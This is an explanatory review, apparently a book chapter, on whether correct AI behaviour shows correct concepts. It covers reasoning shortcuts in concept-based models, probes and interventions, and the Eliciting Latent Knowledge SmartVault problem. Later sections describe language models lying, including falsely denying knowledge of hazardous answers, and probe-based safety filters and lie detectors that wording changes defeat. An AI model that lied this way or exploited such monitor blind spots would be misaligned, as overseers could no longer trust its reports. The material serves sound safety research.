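"If a human can see it" doesn't specify which human. Suppose each of five people has a 60% chance of recognising a car in a foggy photograph, independently of the others. The probability that the car counts as visible is then 8% if all five must recognise it, 68% if a majority must, and 99% if one is enough.

Accepting a single "yes" doesn't work in an experiment where people must choose between two answers, though it may look like the cautious choice for a brake. If all five people see nothing and guess, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them is right. To use this rule, an experimenter would have to let people answer "can't tell".

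Hu and colleagues avoid the choice by pooling the answers, which hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose 100 images at a certain level of blur get five answers each, and 450 of the 500 answers are correct. Everyone may have recognised 90 of the images and nobody the other ten, in which case a network that fails on those ten does as well as people. Or one person in five may have been wrong on each of 50 images, so that a majority recognised every image. A network that fails on ten images then misses things most people can see. Human accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a standard based on the pooled figure would treat the two networks alike.

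People can also disagree about the concept even when they see the image clearly. Someone who classes a pickup truck as "not car" may just use the word differently. In this experiment, ImageNet's categories determined the right answer, so these differences counted as human errors. They would lower the measured accuracy on both the original and changed images, and an engineer who saw only the totals might conclude that people had trouble seeing the images.

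Giving people a clear photograph and plenty of time can show whether they disagree about what they see or about what the concept covers. If they now agree, the earlier disagreement was about what they could see, and the majority's considered answer is a sensible standard for the machine. If they still disagree, more data about blur and frost won't help, and the people who wrote the rule need to settle borderline cases such as a pickup truck.

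## Does correct behaviour show that the concepts are correct?

Correct behaviour does not show that the concepts are correct. If it did, developers could drive a car past thousands of pedestrians and infer from its stopping every time that it recognises pedestrians. They would not need the reference models or the experiments on human vision.

The inference from correct behaviour to correct concepts is easiest to examine in systems that output their concepts. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with two parts. The first part, the concept extractor, turns the input into a short list of named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". The second part works out the final answer from that list alone. In some systems, engineers write the second part as a logical rule, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. Either way, anyone can look up which concepts led to a decision.

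Engineers attach the names to the outputs, but training has to make the output named "pedestrian" respond to pedestrians. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers often supply only the correct final answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong as a result.

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". For one image, the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2. If it treats the two as independent, then

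$$\Pr(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.2) = 0.92.$$

The correct action is to stop, so training rewards the high probability of stopping, 0.92. But suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The extractor has then mixed up the two concepts. Swapping their probabilities would correct the mistake but still give 0.92, so training does not favour the right answer over the wrong one.

### The stop rule and the ambulance

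Let $c$ be the true pair (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Let $\beta(c)$ be the rule's output, and let $\alpha(c)$ be the pair that the extractor reports when the truth is $c$. The relabelling $\alpha$ fits the training data perfectly if

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ that occurs in the data.}$$

A reasoning shortcut is a relabelling that fits but differs from the intended one, $\alpha(c) = c$.

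Suppose all four pairs occur. The extractor must report (0,0) as (0,0), because the car drives on only for that pair. The other three pairs all mean "stop", so it can report each of them as any of the three. That gives $1\times 3\times 3\times 3 = 27$ relabellings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another reports a red light and no pedestrian whenever the car has to stop. With all 27, the car stops exactly when it should. More images wouldn't rule out any shortcuts, because the count already assumes that every combination occurs.

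If pedestrians and red lights never occur together in the data, training does not restrict what the extractor reports for that pair. The number of relabellings rises to $1\times 3\times 3\times 4 = 36$, and in nine of them the extractor reports a pedestrian at a red light as an empty road.

Engineers can reduce the number of possible relabellings by adding a second output, "both present". The extractor must then report (1,1) correctly, and it can confuse only a lone pedestrian with a lone red light, which leaves $2\times 2 = 4$ relabellings. If someone also labels the concepts in images of lone pedestrians, two remain, the correct one and a shortcut that reports a lone red light as a lone pedestrian.

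None of this matters to the car's passengers as long as the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Its engineers reuse the extractor, which has a perfect record, and change only the rule. If the extractor has learned to swap the two concepts, it reports a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives into the pedestrian.

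| What the training data contain | Relabellings that fit | Of these, relabellings that miss a pedestrian under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" labels, but never a pedestrian and a red light together | 36 | 24 |
| "Stop" labels for all four pairs | 27 | 15 |
| The same, plus concept labels for lone pedestrians | 9 | 3 |
| "Stop" and "both present" labels for all four pairs | 4 | 2 |
| The same, plus concept labels for lone pedestrians | 2 | 0 |

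These counts are not probabilities, because a network may learn some relabellings much more readily than others. In the last row, the remaining shortcut would make the ambulance stop at every red light, which would cause no collisions but would make the emergency exception useless.

All 27 relabellings are harmless under the original rule, but engineers have to check again whenever the rule changes, as they do with a new controller. A formal proof wouldn't expose the shortcuts, because a proof that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" output is on would be valid for all 27.

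### When training does force the intended concepts

Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must have learned the intended ones. Whether concepts are identifiable depends on the rule, the data, the training objective and the network's design.

If the extractor can learn any relabelling, correct final answers identify the concepts only when each combination of concepts in the data has its own answer. The extractor can confuse any two combinations that share an answer, even with unlimited data. BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashcam images, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow 2,097,152 combinations. A car has far fewer possible actions, so action labels alone can't identify the concepts.

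Marconato and colleagues give a theorem that also covers less flexible extractors. It assumes that the input determines the true concepts, which excludes cases like the child hidden behind a parked van. It also assumes that the concepts determine the final answer, and that a model gains nothing by dividing probability among combinations of concepts that give different answers. Under these conditions, if no deterministic shortcut exists, every model that fits the data perfectly, including one that reports probabilities, has learned the intended concepts.

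Restricting the extractor can rule out many unintended relabellings. If engineers could make each output depend on only one kind of object, only the intended relabelling and the complete exchange would remain of the 27 for the stop rule. If they could also ensure that the red-light output depends on traffic lights, for example by giving it only the part of the image where a map places the signal, they would rule out the exchange too.

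Whether correct answers show that the concepts are correct can depend on the training data. In a common benchmark, a network reads two handwritten digits separately, and a fixed rule adds them. Suppose the training set contains only two examples, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits give both correct sums. One of them reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1, and 2 as 4. Now add two examples, 5 and 5 with the sum 10, and 5 and 3 with the sum 8. To get the first of these right, the network must read 5 correctly, and the other sums then require it to read 2, 3 and 4 correctly too.

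The pair of fives also illustrates a guarantee for finite data, which Marconato and colleagues take from Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. The guarantee covers settings where the same network is applied to each of $k$ independent inputs. It requires the rule to give a different answer for each concept when that concept is repeated across all $k$ inputs, so two fives must not give the same answer as two sixes. Addition meets this condition. "Exactly one of these two bits is 1" does not, because two zeros and two ones both give "no", and a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right.

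If the rule passes, the concept error is at most on the order of the final-answer error raised to the power $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. Suppose a network misreads 5 as 6 in 1% of images. Given two independent images of 5, it misreads both in one of 10,000 cases, and under the rule this always produces a wrong final answer. A final-answer error of 0.01% therefore guarantees only that the concept error is around 1% or less, ignoring a constant. The number of training examples needed to push the concept error below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples with two inputs and 32 times as many with five.

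The identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, but it allows for many kinds of rule and network. The finite-data guarantee gives a sample size, but only for networks that process each input separately and have limited complexity. Both assume that training and use involve the same combinations of concepts. (Failures under other kinds of distribution shift are a wider problem for testing.)

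### Measured concepts and measured answers

A shortcut could exist in theory without any network learning it. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained several models without concept labels and scored their final answers and their concepts. The table reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. In Clevr, a logical formula sorts computer-generated scenes of simple objects into three classes.

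| Task | Rule | F1 for final answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | Supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Clevr | Supplied | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Clevr | Learned | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The digit results agree with the theory. Addition passes the repeated-concept test, and the networks learned the digits. The odd-or-even rule fails the test because any digit added to itself gives an even number. With that rule, the networks got nearly all the answers right but misread most digits. Processing each digit separately didn't prevent the misreading.

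Two other models that learned the odd-or-even rule scored 0.07 for concepts. A model that reads every even digit as one value and every odd digit as another would score almost exactly the same, because those two values would each get an F1 of 0.33 and the other eight would get 0, for an average of 0.067. Bortolotti and colleagues' separate measure of how many concepts a model merges supports this explanation, since it shows these models using only two of the ten digits. They attribute the merging to simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn the simplest solution that works.

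They then trained a concept bottleneck model on pairs in which both digits were even, both were odd, or an odd digit came before an even one. It scored 0.99 on new pairs of the same kinds, but 0.01 on pairs with an even digit first and an odd one second, which were not in the training data.

One shortcut that would cause this failure is to encode odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second code from the first. The training pairs give 0 or 1, which happen to be the right answers. An even digit followed by an odd one gives $-1$, a value that did not occur in training.

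Supplying labels for every concept raised the score on the unfamiliar pairs only to 0.40, because the model still had to learn the rule from incomplete data. Training the rule on correct concepts paired with their answers left the score at 0.01. Doing both raised it to 0.97.

These tasks are small and have artificial rules, and Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. But the results show that shortcuts arise in ordinary training without anyone trying to produce them.

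### How hard is it to rule shortcuts out?

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training a network, because the number of shortcuts depends only on the rule, the data and the restrictions on the extractor. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work out how difficult this search is. They relabel individual outputs instead of whole combinations, and their theory assumes that each output gets exactly one name and each name is used once. Counted this way, the stop rule has only one shortcut, which swaps pedestrians and red lights, so their numbers aren't comparable with the 26 above.

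Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. One example proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works in every case where there is none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true. Finding the fewest additions that repair a task is NP-hard when they are chosen from a list in which each item may fix the meaning of several outputs. These are worst-case results, and particular tasks can be much easier.

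Simple checks can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each output is one higher than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping the meanings of any two outputs breaks the rule, so an engineer who tested every pair would find nothing wrong. But the rule still holds if the three outputs mean 1, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1.

Takemura and colleagues therefore use a program that searches through all possible names. They ran it on eight benchmarks, and each search took about half a second or less. With one name per output, it proved that two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts. It found one shortcut in each of two others, and thousands in two tasks about visual patterns. On BDD-OIA and a second driving benchmark, SDD-OIA, it stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts.

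Finding 10,000 shortcuts quickly is easy when shortcuts are very common. Proving that none are left is harder, and the searches that ran to completion involved at most ten outputs, compared with 21 in the driving tasks. Takemura and colleagues also represented each driving task and each visual-pattern task by two to eight made-up examples. A full training set would add restrictions and might leave far fewer shortcuts.

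The repair algorithm finds a shortcut, picks an output that the shortcut misnames, fixes the meaning of that output, and repeats. On BDD-OIA it fixed all 21 outputs, so the repair amounted to specifying every concept by hand. On SDD-OIA it reportedly failed within 100 rounds, which the paper links to the difficulty of minimal repair. That can't be the explanation if the algorithm ran as printed, because each round fixes a new output and 21 rounds would be enough.

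### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the worst case, an annotator has to cover every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million. Far fewer labels are needed when the extractor handles each object separately, because a label for a pedestrian in one scene then also counts in others. Choosing carefully what to label also reduces the number. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four outputs and eight possible sets of names, in which two well-chosen questions are enough to find the right set. Another variant needs fewer labels because it ties each concept to a few labelled examples, called prototypes, but it works only if images of the same concept end up close together inside the network.

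Developers could let another AI model supply the labels, which costs less. Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic concepts wrong, and the extractor would then learn their mistakes.

Training on more tasks avoids concept labels but requires more final answers. Its effect depends on which tasks the developers add. With the two training examples from before (4 and 5, 3 and 2), these are the numbers of readings that fit:

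| Answers supplied for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the right sum, 9, and the right product, 20, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading, but it is the comparison that settles the order.

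Adding facts to the rule can take even less work, because it needs no extra labels. For example, engineers could add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reported pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared beside a green light. This method requires scenes of that kind and an engineer who thinks of the right fact. It can't help in the digit task, because the rule there already defines addition completely.

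Other methods change the training objective without adding information about what the concepts mean. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which discourages it from merging 4 and 5 but not from swapping them. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments on the odd-or-even task, such methods did not improve the quality of the concepts or the learned rule, although one of them, contrastive learning, stopped the networks from merging digits.

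If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least make the model's output show that the right meaning is uncertain. One method is to train several models and compare their concepts. If the models all fit the data but their concepts differ, the data don't determine which meaning is right. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, though, because the models may all have learned the same simple one.

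Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result from a single model by averaging its answers over the symmetries of the rule. Let $G$ be the set of relabellings that keep the final answer the same and can be undone. If the model gives the combination $c$ a probability of $p(c \mid x)$ for image $x$, the averaged model gives it

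$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} p(g^{-1}(c) \mid x).$$

For the stop rule, $G$ contains the six ways of reordering the three "stop" pairs. The other 21 relabellings merge pairs, so they have no inverse. When the model gives stopping a probability of one, averaging gives each of the three pairs a probability of one third. The model still stops when it should, but it now reports a two-thirds chance of a pedestrian whether the image shows a pedestrian, a red light or both.

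Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that, on digit tasks, this averaging gave more accurate probabilities than an ensemble of models. But the ambulance would have to stop at every red light, because it could never rule out a pedestrian. Averaging also discards the right answer if the original model happened to learn it. Its main use is to show engineers which concepts need labels.

The model also has to assign probabilities to pairs of concept values. If it treated a pedestrian and a red light as independent and gave each a probability of two thirds, it would assign $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13$, or 11%, to there being neither, and so only 89% to stopping. Training penalises that uncertainty, which pushes such a model to commit to one meaning.

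No remedy has yet been shown to be sufficient on real driving images. Marconato and colleagues' overview lists four that researchers have tried on the BDD-OIA driving dataset, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut.

### Networks without a list of concepts

Many networks, including language models, have no outputs named after concepts. Takemura and colleagues analyse only systems with explicit rules, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave general neural networks and language models to future work.

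The negative result carries over all the same. Suppose the model for the stop rule has to learn the rule as well, so that it can assign "stop" or "go" to each of the four reported pairs as it likes. The number of combinations of extractor and rule that give perfect stopping is then

$$4\times 1\times 3^3 + 6\times 2\times 2^3 + 4\times 3\times 1^3 = 216,$$

where the three terms cover rules that assign "go" to one, two and three pairs. Only eight of the 216 have the intended concepts, even if we allow the model to exchange the two names or reverse the meaning of 0 and 1. An ordinary network doesn't have to pass its information through two yes-or-no outputs at all, so perfect stopping is even weaker evidence that it distinguishes pedestrians from red lights.

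The positive results are harder to apply to an ordinary network, because a proof that no shortcut exists starts from a list of concepts and a rule that connects them to the answer. Someone would first have to find out which of the network's internal activity represents each concept and how the rest of the network uses it.

The same ambiguity can arise in a language model. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests that are dangerous and requests to copy copyrighted texts. Refusing is correct in both cases, so the training doesn't require the model to tell them apart. If the developer later buys a licence for the texts and trains the model to copy them on request, the model may also become more willing to answer dangerous requests. The developer can't tell from the earlier correct refusals whether this will happen.

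## Can a concept be checked by looking inside the system?

Before a language model refuses a request, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it reads. The developer can record these activations. If a pattern in them appears with dangerous requests but not with requests for copyrighted texts, the model at least represents the difference between the two.

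Checking the model's answer to every possible input isn't a realistic alternative. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its output into human terms gives the same answer as translating the input into human terms and letting the person work out the answer. Guaranteeing this for every input requires a table with one row per input, and an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels already has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{30}$. (This is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to what they write, but still too many rows for anyone to fill in.) The table is far smaller if the answer depends on just a few concepts inside the model. This helps only if someone has translated those concepts correctly, and checking that translation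 is the difficult part.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. An engineer collects labelled examples, runs the model on them without changing it, and records the activations $z$ at one layer. The engineer then fits a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\text{score}(z) = v\cdot z + b$$

is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent, and tests the result on examples left out of the training.

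A linear probe's high accuracy shows that the network's activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network uses it. A braking network that stops for any solid obstacle may still encode the colour of a pedestrian's coat, because the colour was in the pixels. High accuracy also doesn't show that the probe detects the intended concept. If nearly all the pedestrians in the labelled photographs are standing on pavements, a probe that detects pavements will score very well.

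Even a probe that detects a concept perfectly can give weight to neurons that don't represent it. Suppose one neuron outputs $c + n$, where $c$ is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the brightness of the scene. A second neuron outputs $n$. Subtracting the second output from the first gives exactly $c$, so the best probe gives the two neurons weights of equal size, even though the second contains no information about pedestrians and the rest of the network may not use its output.

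To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations and watch what happens to the output. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the two usual interventions are

$$z' = z + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad z' = z - (v\cdot z)\,v.$$

Researchers can test a direction inside the network by adding more of whatever it represents or by removing it. If removing a "pedestrian" direction stops a self-driving car from braking for pedestrians but not for lorries, this is good evidence that the network uses that direction to brake for pedestrians.

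Interventions can distinguish between probes that are equally accurate. A difference-in-means probe takes the average activation when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent. In the example with two neurons, this picks out the first neuron alone, as long as brightness is unrelated to pedestrians. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found that intervening along such directions changed language models' answers far more than intervening along directions from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, even though the two kinds of probe were about equally good at reading the models' knowledge.

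An intervention can still give a misleading result. A large $\alpha$ may push the network into a state that no real input produces. Removing a direction may do nothing because the network also computes the concept somewhere else.

Concept activation vectors, an early method from 2018, combined a probe with a sensitivity test for a concept the researcher had to choose in advance. To test whether a network's score for "zebra" was sensitive to stripes, for example, a researcher trained a classifier to distinguish the network's activations for striped images from those for random images, then calculated whether a tiny step in the "striped" direction would raise the score.

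Sparse autoencoders look for candidate concepts without labels. They are networks trained to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

$$z \approx \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0.$$

People then name an entry by looking at the texts or images that activate it most strongly. This could reveal a concept nobody had thought to test, such as a "pavement" entry that is active whenever the car brakes. But the name is a guess based on the strongest examples. An entry named "requests about poison" may be inactive for half of such requests, so engineers have to check it against labelled cases, as they would a probe.

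### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Several groups have proposed probes as safety filters for language models. These probes would use the model's activations to identify harmful requests and block them before the model answers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models, using published collections of harmful and harmless requests, and then tested them on other collections. The table gives the percentage of requests that the probes for Llama 3.1 70B classified correctly.

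| Harmful requests in training | Familiar data | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) | Dolly (all harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 85.6 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 94.6 |

On unfamiliar data, the second probe flagged harmless requests about ten times as often as harmful ones (5.4% versus about 0.5%). Across all seven models, accuracy was 56 to 99 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar harmful collections than on familiar data.

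A likely reason is that the probe learned to tell questions from instructions. The harmful training examples were largely questions, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which is mostly instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of harmful instructions, so such a probe would classify nearly all of them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues' other experiments also suggest that the probes rely on wording. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with harmful examples from AdvBench, classified 99.5% of the original requests correctly but only 20.6% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probes also flagged as harmful between 40% and 80% of harmless sentences with alarming words, such as "How to kill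 a Python process".

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases and has no access to activations. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. A probe's score of 99% on such data is therefore poor evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary.

These results are stronger evidence against the probes than against the models. The harmful and harmless training requests came from different collections with different styles, so a probe could separate them by style as easily as by harm. This is another reasoning shortcut, but in the probe instead of the model. A model could represent harm quite well even if a probe trained on these data missed it. Better training data would include pairs like the bomb and the bread, along with harmless sentences full of alarming words, so that style and vocabulary would no longer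 distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Detecting lies

Researchers have put even more work into probes for deception. Most of these researchers define a lie as a statement the model believes is false, and take the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in every combination of training and test subjects. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

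The prompt that produces the lies generally has a strong effect on how well these probes work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. No single probe did much better than the baseline across all types of deception. Choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results gave a gain more than three times as large, which is encouraging for a developer who knows which type to expect.

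von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the lie. They gave three language models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. A model with the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" claims that the Moon landing was filmed on a set, while the same model as an ordinary assistant states that it was real.

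In this form of the test, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can tell them apart by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a third test, they gave the model a sum and a formatting instruction, such as "put the answer in square brackets". The false answer, "[11]", was in the requested format, and the true answer, "(13)", was not.

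The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | True answer breaks the formatting instruction |
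|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe still worked under the persona prompt but failed the formatting test almost completely, which suggests that it had learned to detect obedience as well as truth. The usual training data don't separate the two, because a model's truthful answers normally also follow its instructions. To separate them, von Klinski and colleagues built training data that included questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled both the false answer that follows the prompt and the true answer that doesn't.

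The perfect score on the formatting test isn't surprising, since the data were designed to remove that confusion. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, though the persona test also sets truth against obedience. Other confusions remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Nobody has identified the reason for this result.

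The researchers also had to decide what the probe should detect. If the assistant says something false while playing a flat-earther, they count it as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant would normally say. A novelist who asked for the flat-earther's dialogue would consider that a false alarm. A probe can therefore be excellent at detecting falsehood but unsuitable for detecting an intention to mislead the user.

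Role-play may also help build better probes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricted probes to the few directions along which a model's activations differ most between role-played characters. These probes transferred to new data sets better than probes that could use all the activations. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried a related method, subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. With some added characters, the resulting direction transferred better than ordinary probes on three of four models.

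Al Zami and colleagues then examined lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

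When the words were held fixed, the main persona directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma they reached the edge of the range of the random directions, and on Mistral one clearly exceeded it. In a small intervention test, pushing a model's activations along such a direction reduced its disclosure of a hidden fact. A direction can therefore influence whether a model reveals something but be little help in judging whether a particular denial is a lie.

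The strictest practical test allows very few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in a data set. The highest share of lies that any detector caught on any model was 47%.

### Inspecting example image parts

A probe outputs a number, and an engineer has to work out what that number measures. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) presents an image classifier that links its concepts to pictures. It is a concept bottleneck model, so it derives its final answer from named concepts, and it derives those concepts from stored image parts called prototypes.

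1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a portrait.
2. An encoder compares each part with every prototype and gives prototype $j$ a probability $q_j$.
3. A table lists the concepts that go with each prototype, with a probability $\pi_{jk}$ for concept $k$.
4. The model combines the two for each part:

$$\Pr(\text{concept } k) = \sum_j q_j\,\pi_{jk}.$$

For example, the hair in a photograph might match a blond prototype with probability 0.9 and a brown one with 0.1. If the table gives "blond" a probability of 0.98 for the first prototype and 0.02 for the second, the overall probability of "blond" is $0.9\times0.98 + 0.1\times0.02 = 0.884$.

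A person can go through the table row by row and check that each picture shows the concepts listed beside it. Halfway through training, the model's designers replace every prototype with the closest real image part from the training data, so the pictures aren't blurry. The model also recomputes each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the prototype can't carry information that the picture lacks.

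This costs little accuracy in most cases. The table compares the percentages with those of a standard concept bottleneck model. (Concept accuracy gives equal weight to the presence and absence of a concept.)

| Images | Prototypes | Concept accuracy, with prototypes | Concept accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, with prototypes | Task accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 30 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
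| Celebrity faces | 120 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Birds | 350 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 63.4 | 63.6 |

Colamonaco and colleagues also tested whether editing the table can correct a misaligned concept. In the training data, they relabelled each 3 as 1 and each 4 as 8 with a probability of 30%. As a result, some prototypes in the table showed one digit but were labelled as another. Correcting these rows raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. Neither fix required retraining the network, whereas in a standard model the same mistake would be spread over thousands of weights.

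A missing case is much harder to spot than a wrong label, such as a 3 labeled "1". Suppose a pedestrian detector's table has forty correctly labeled pictures of people walking and standing, but none of anyone sitting in the road. An inspector who checks every row will find no errors, and has to notice that pictures of people sitting are missing.

The table also doesn't explain how images are compared. It defines "pedestrian" as "looks like one of these pictures", but the encoder, an ordinary neural network, determines what counts as looking alike. It could match a road worker in reflective strips with a picture of a traffic cone. The model would then miss the worker even though both rows of the table were correct. An inspector can discover this only by running the model on new images and checking which prototypes it selects.

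The inspector learns less on the bird images because the model treats the whole photograph as a single part and works from another network's representation of it instead of the pixels. A prototype that shows an entire bird doesn't reveal whether "long beak" depends on the beak or on the water behind it.

Adding prototypes generally makes the model more accurate but also makes it take longer to inspect. With 350 prototypes and 20 concepts, there are 7,000 entries to check. At ten seconds each, one pass takes over 19 hours, and the reviewer's attention will lapse well before the end. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but their experiments don't measure how reliably people find the bad rows.

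### When people can't judge the situation

Inspecting prototypes works because a person can recognise a 3. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when people can't tell what they are looking at. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

A learned predictor uses video from the vault's camera and a proposed plan of action for the vault's machinery to predict what the camera will show next. A search program considers many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look perfect to people.

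To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the picture will be there. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that the predictor uses but doesn't output. They propose adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state $z$ and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter only on situations they understand. Let $c^*(s)$ be the true answer in state $s$, and let $H(x)$ be the answer a person gives after seeing the video and actions $x$. Two very different reporters are possible:

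$$R_{\text{direct}}(z) = c^*(\hat s(z)), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(z) = H(\hat x(z)).$$

The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, works out the state of the vault, $\hat s(z)$, from the predictor's internal state and translates it into a human answer. The second, the human simulator, takes only the actions and video, $\hat x(z)$, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

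The training data contain only situations in which people are right, so $H(x) = c^*(s)$ in all of them. If the predictor is accurate, both reporters answer correctly on all the training data, so training does not favor either one.

When the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the 20 wrong ones. Training penalises the direct translator because it answers those 20 correctly and so disagrees with the labels.

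Adding more cameras, or having better-equipped people label harder cases, should catch more tricks. But a reporter that simulates the better-equipped people fits the new labels equally well, and it still fails on anything that would fool them. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of such improvements and argue that none solves the problem.

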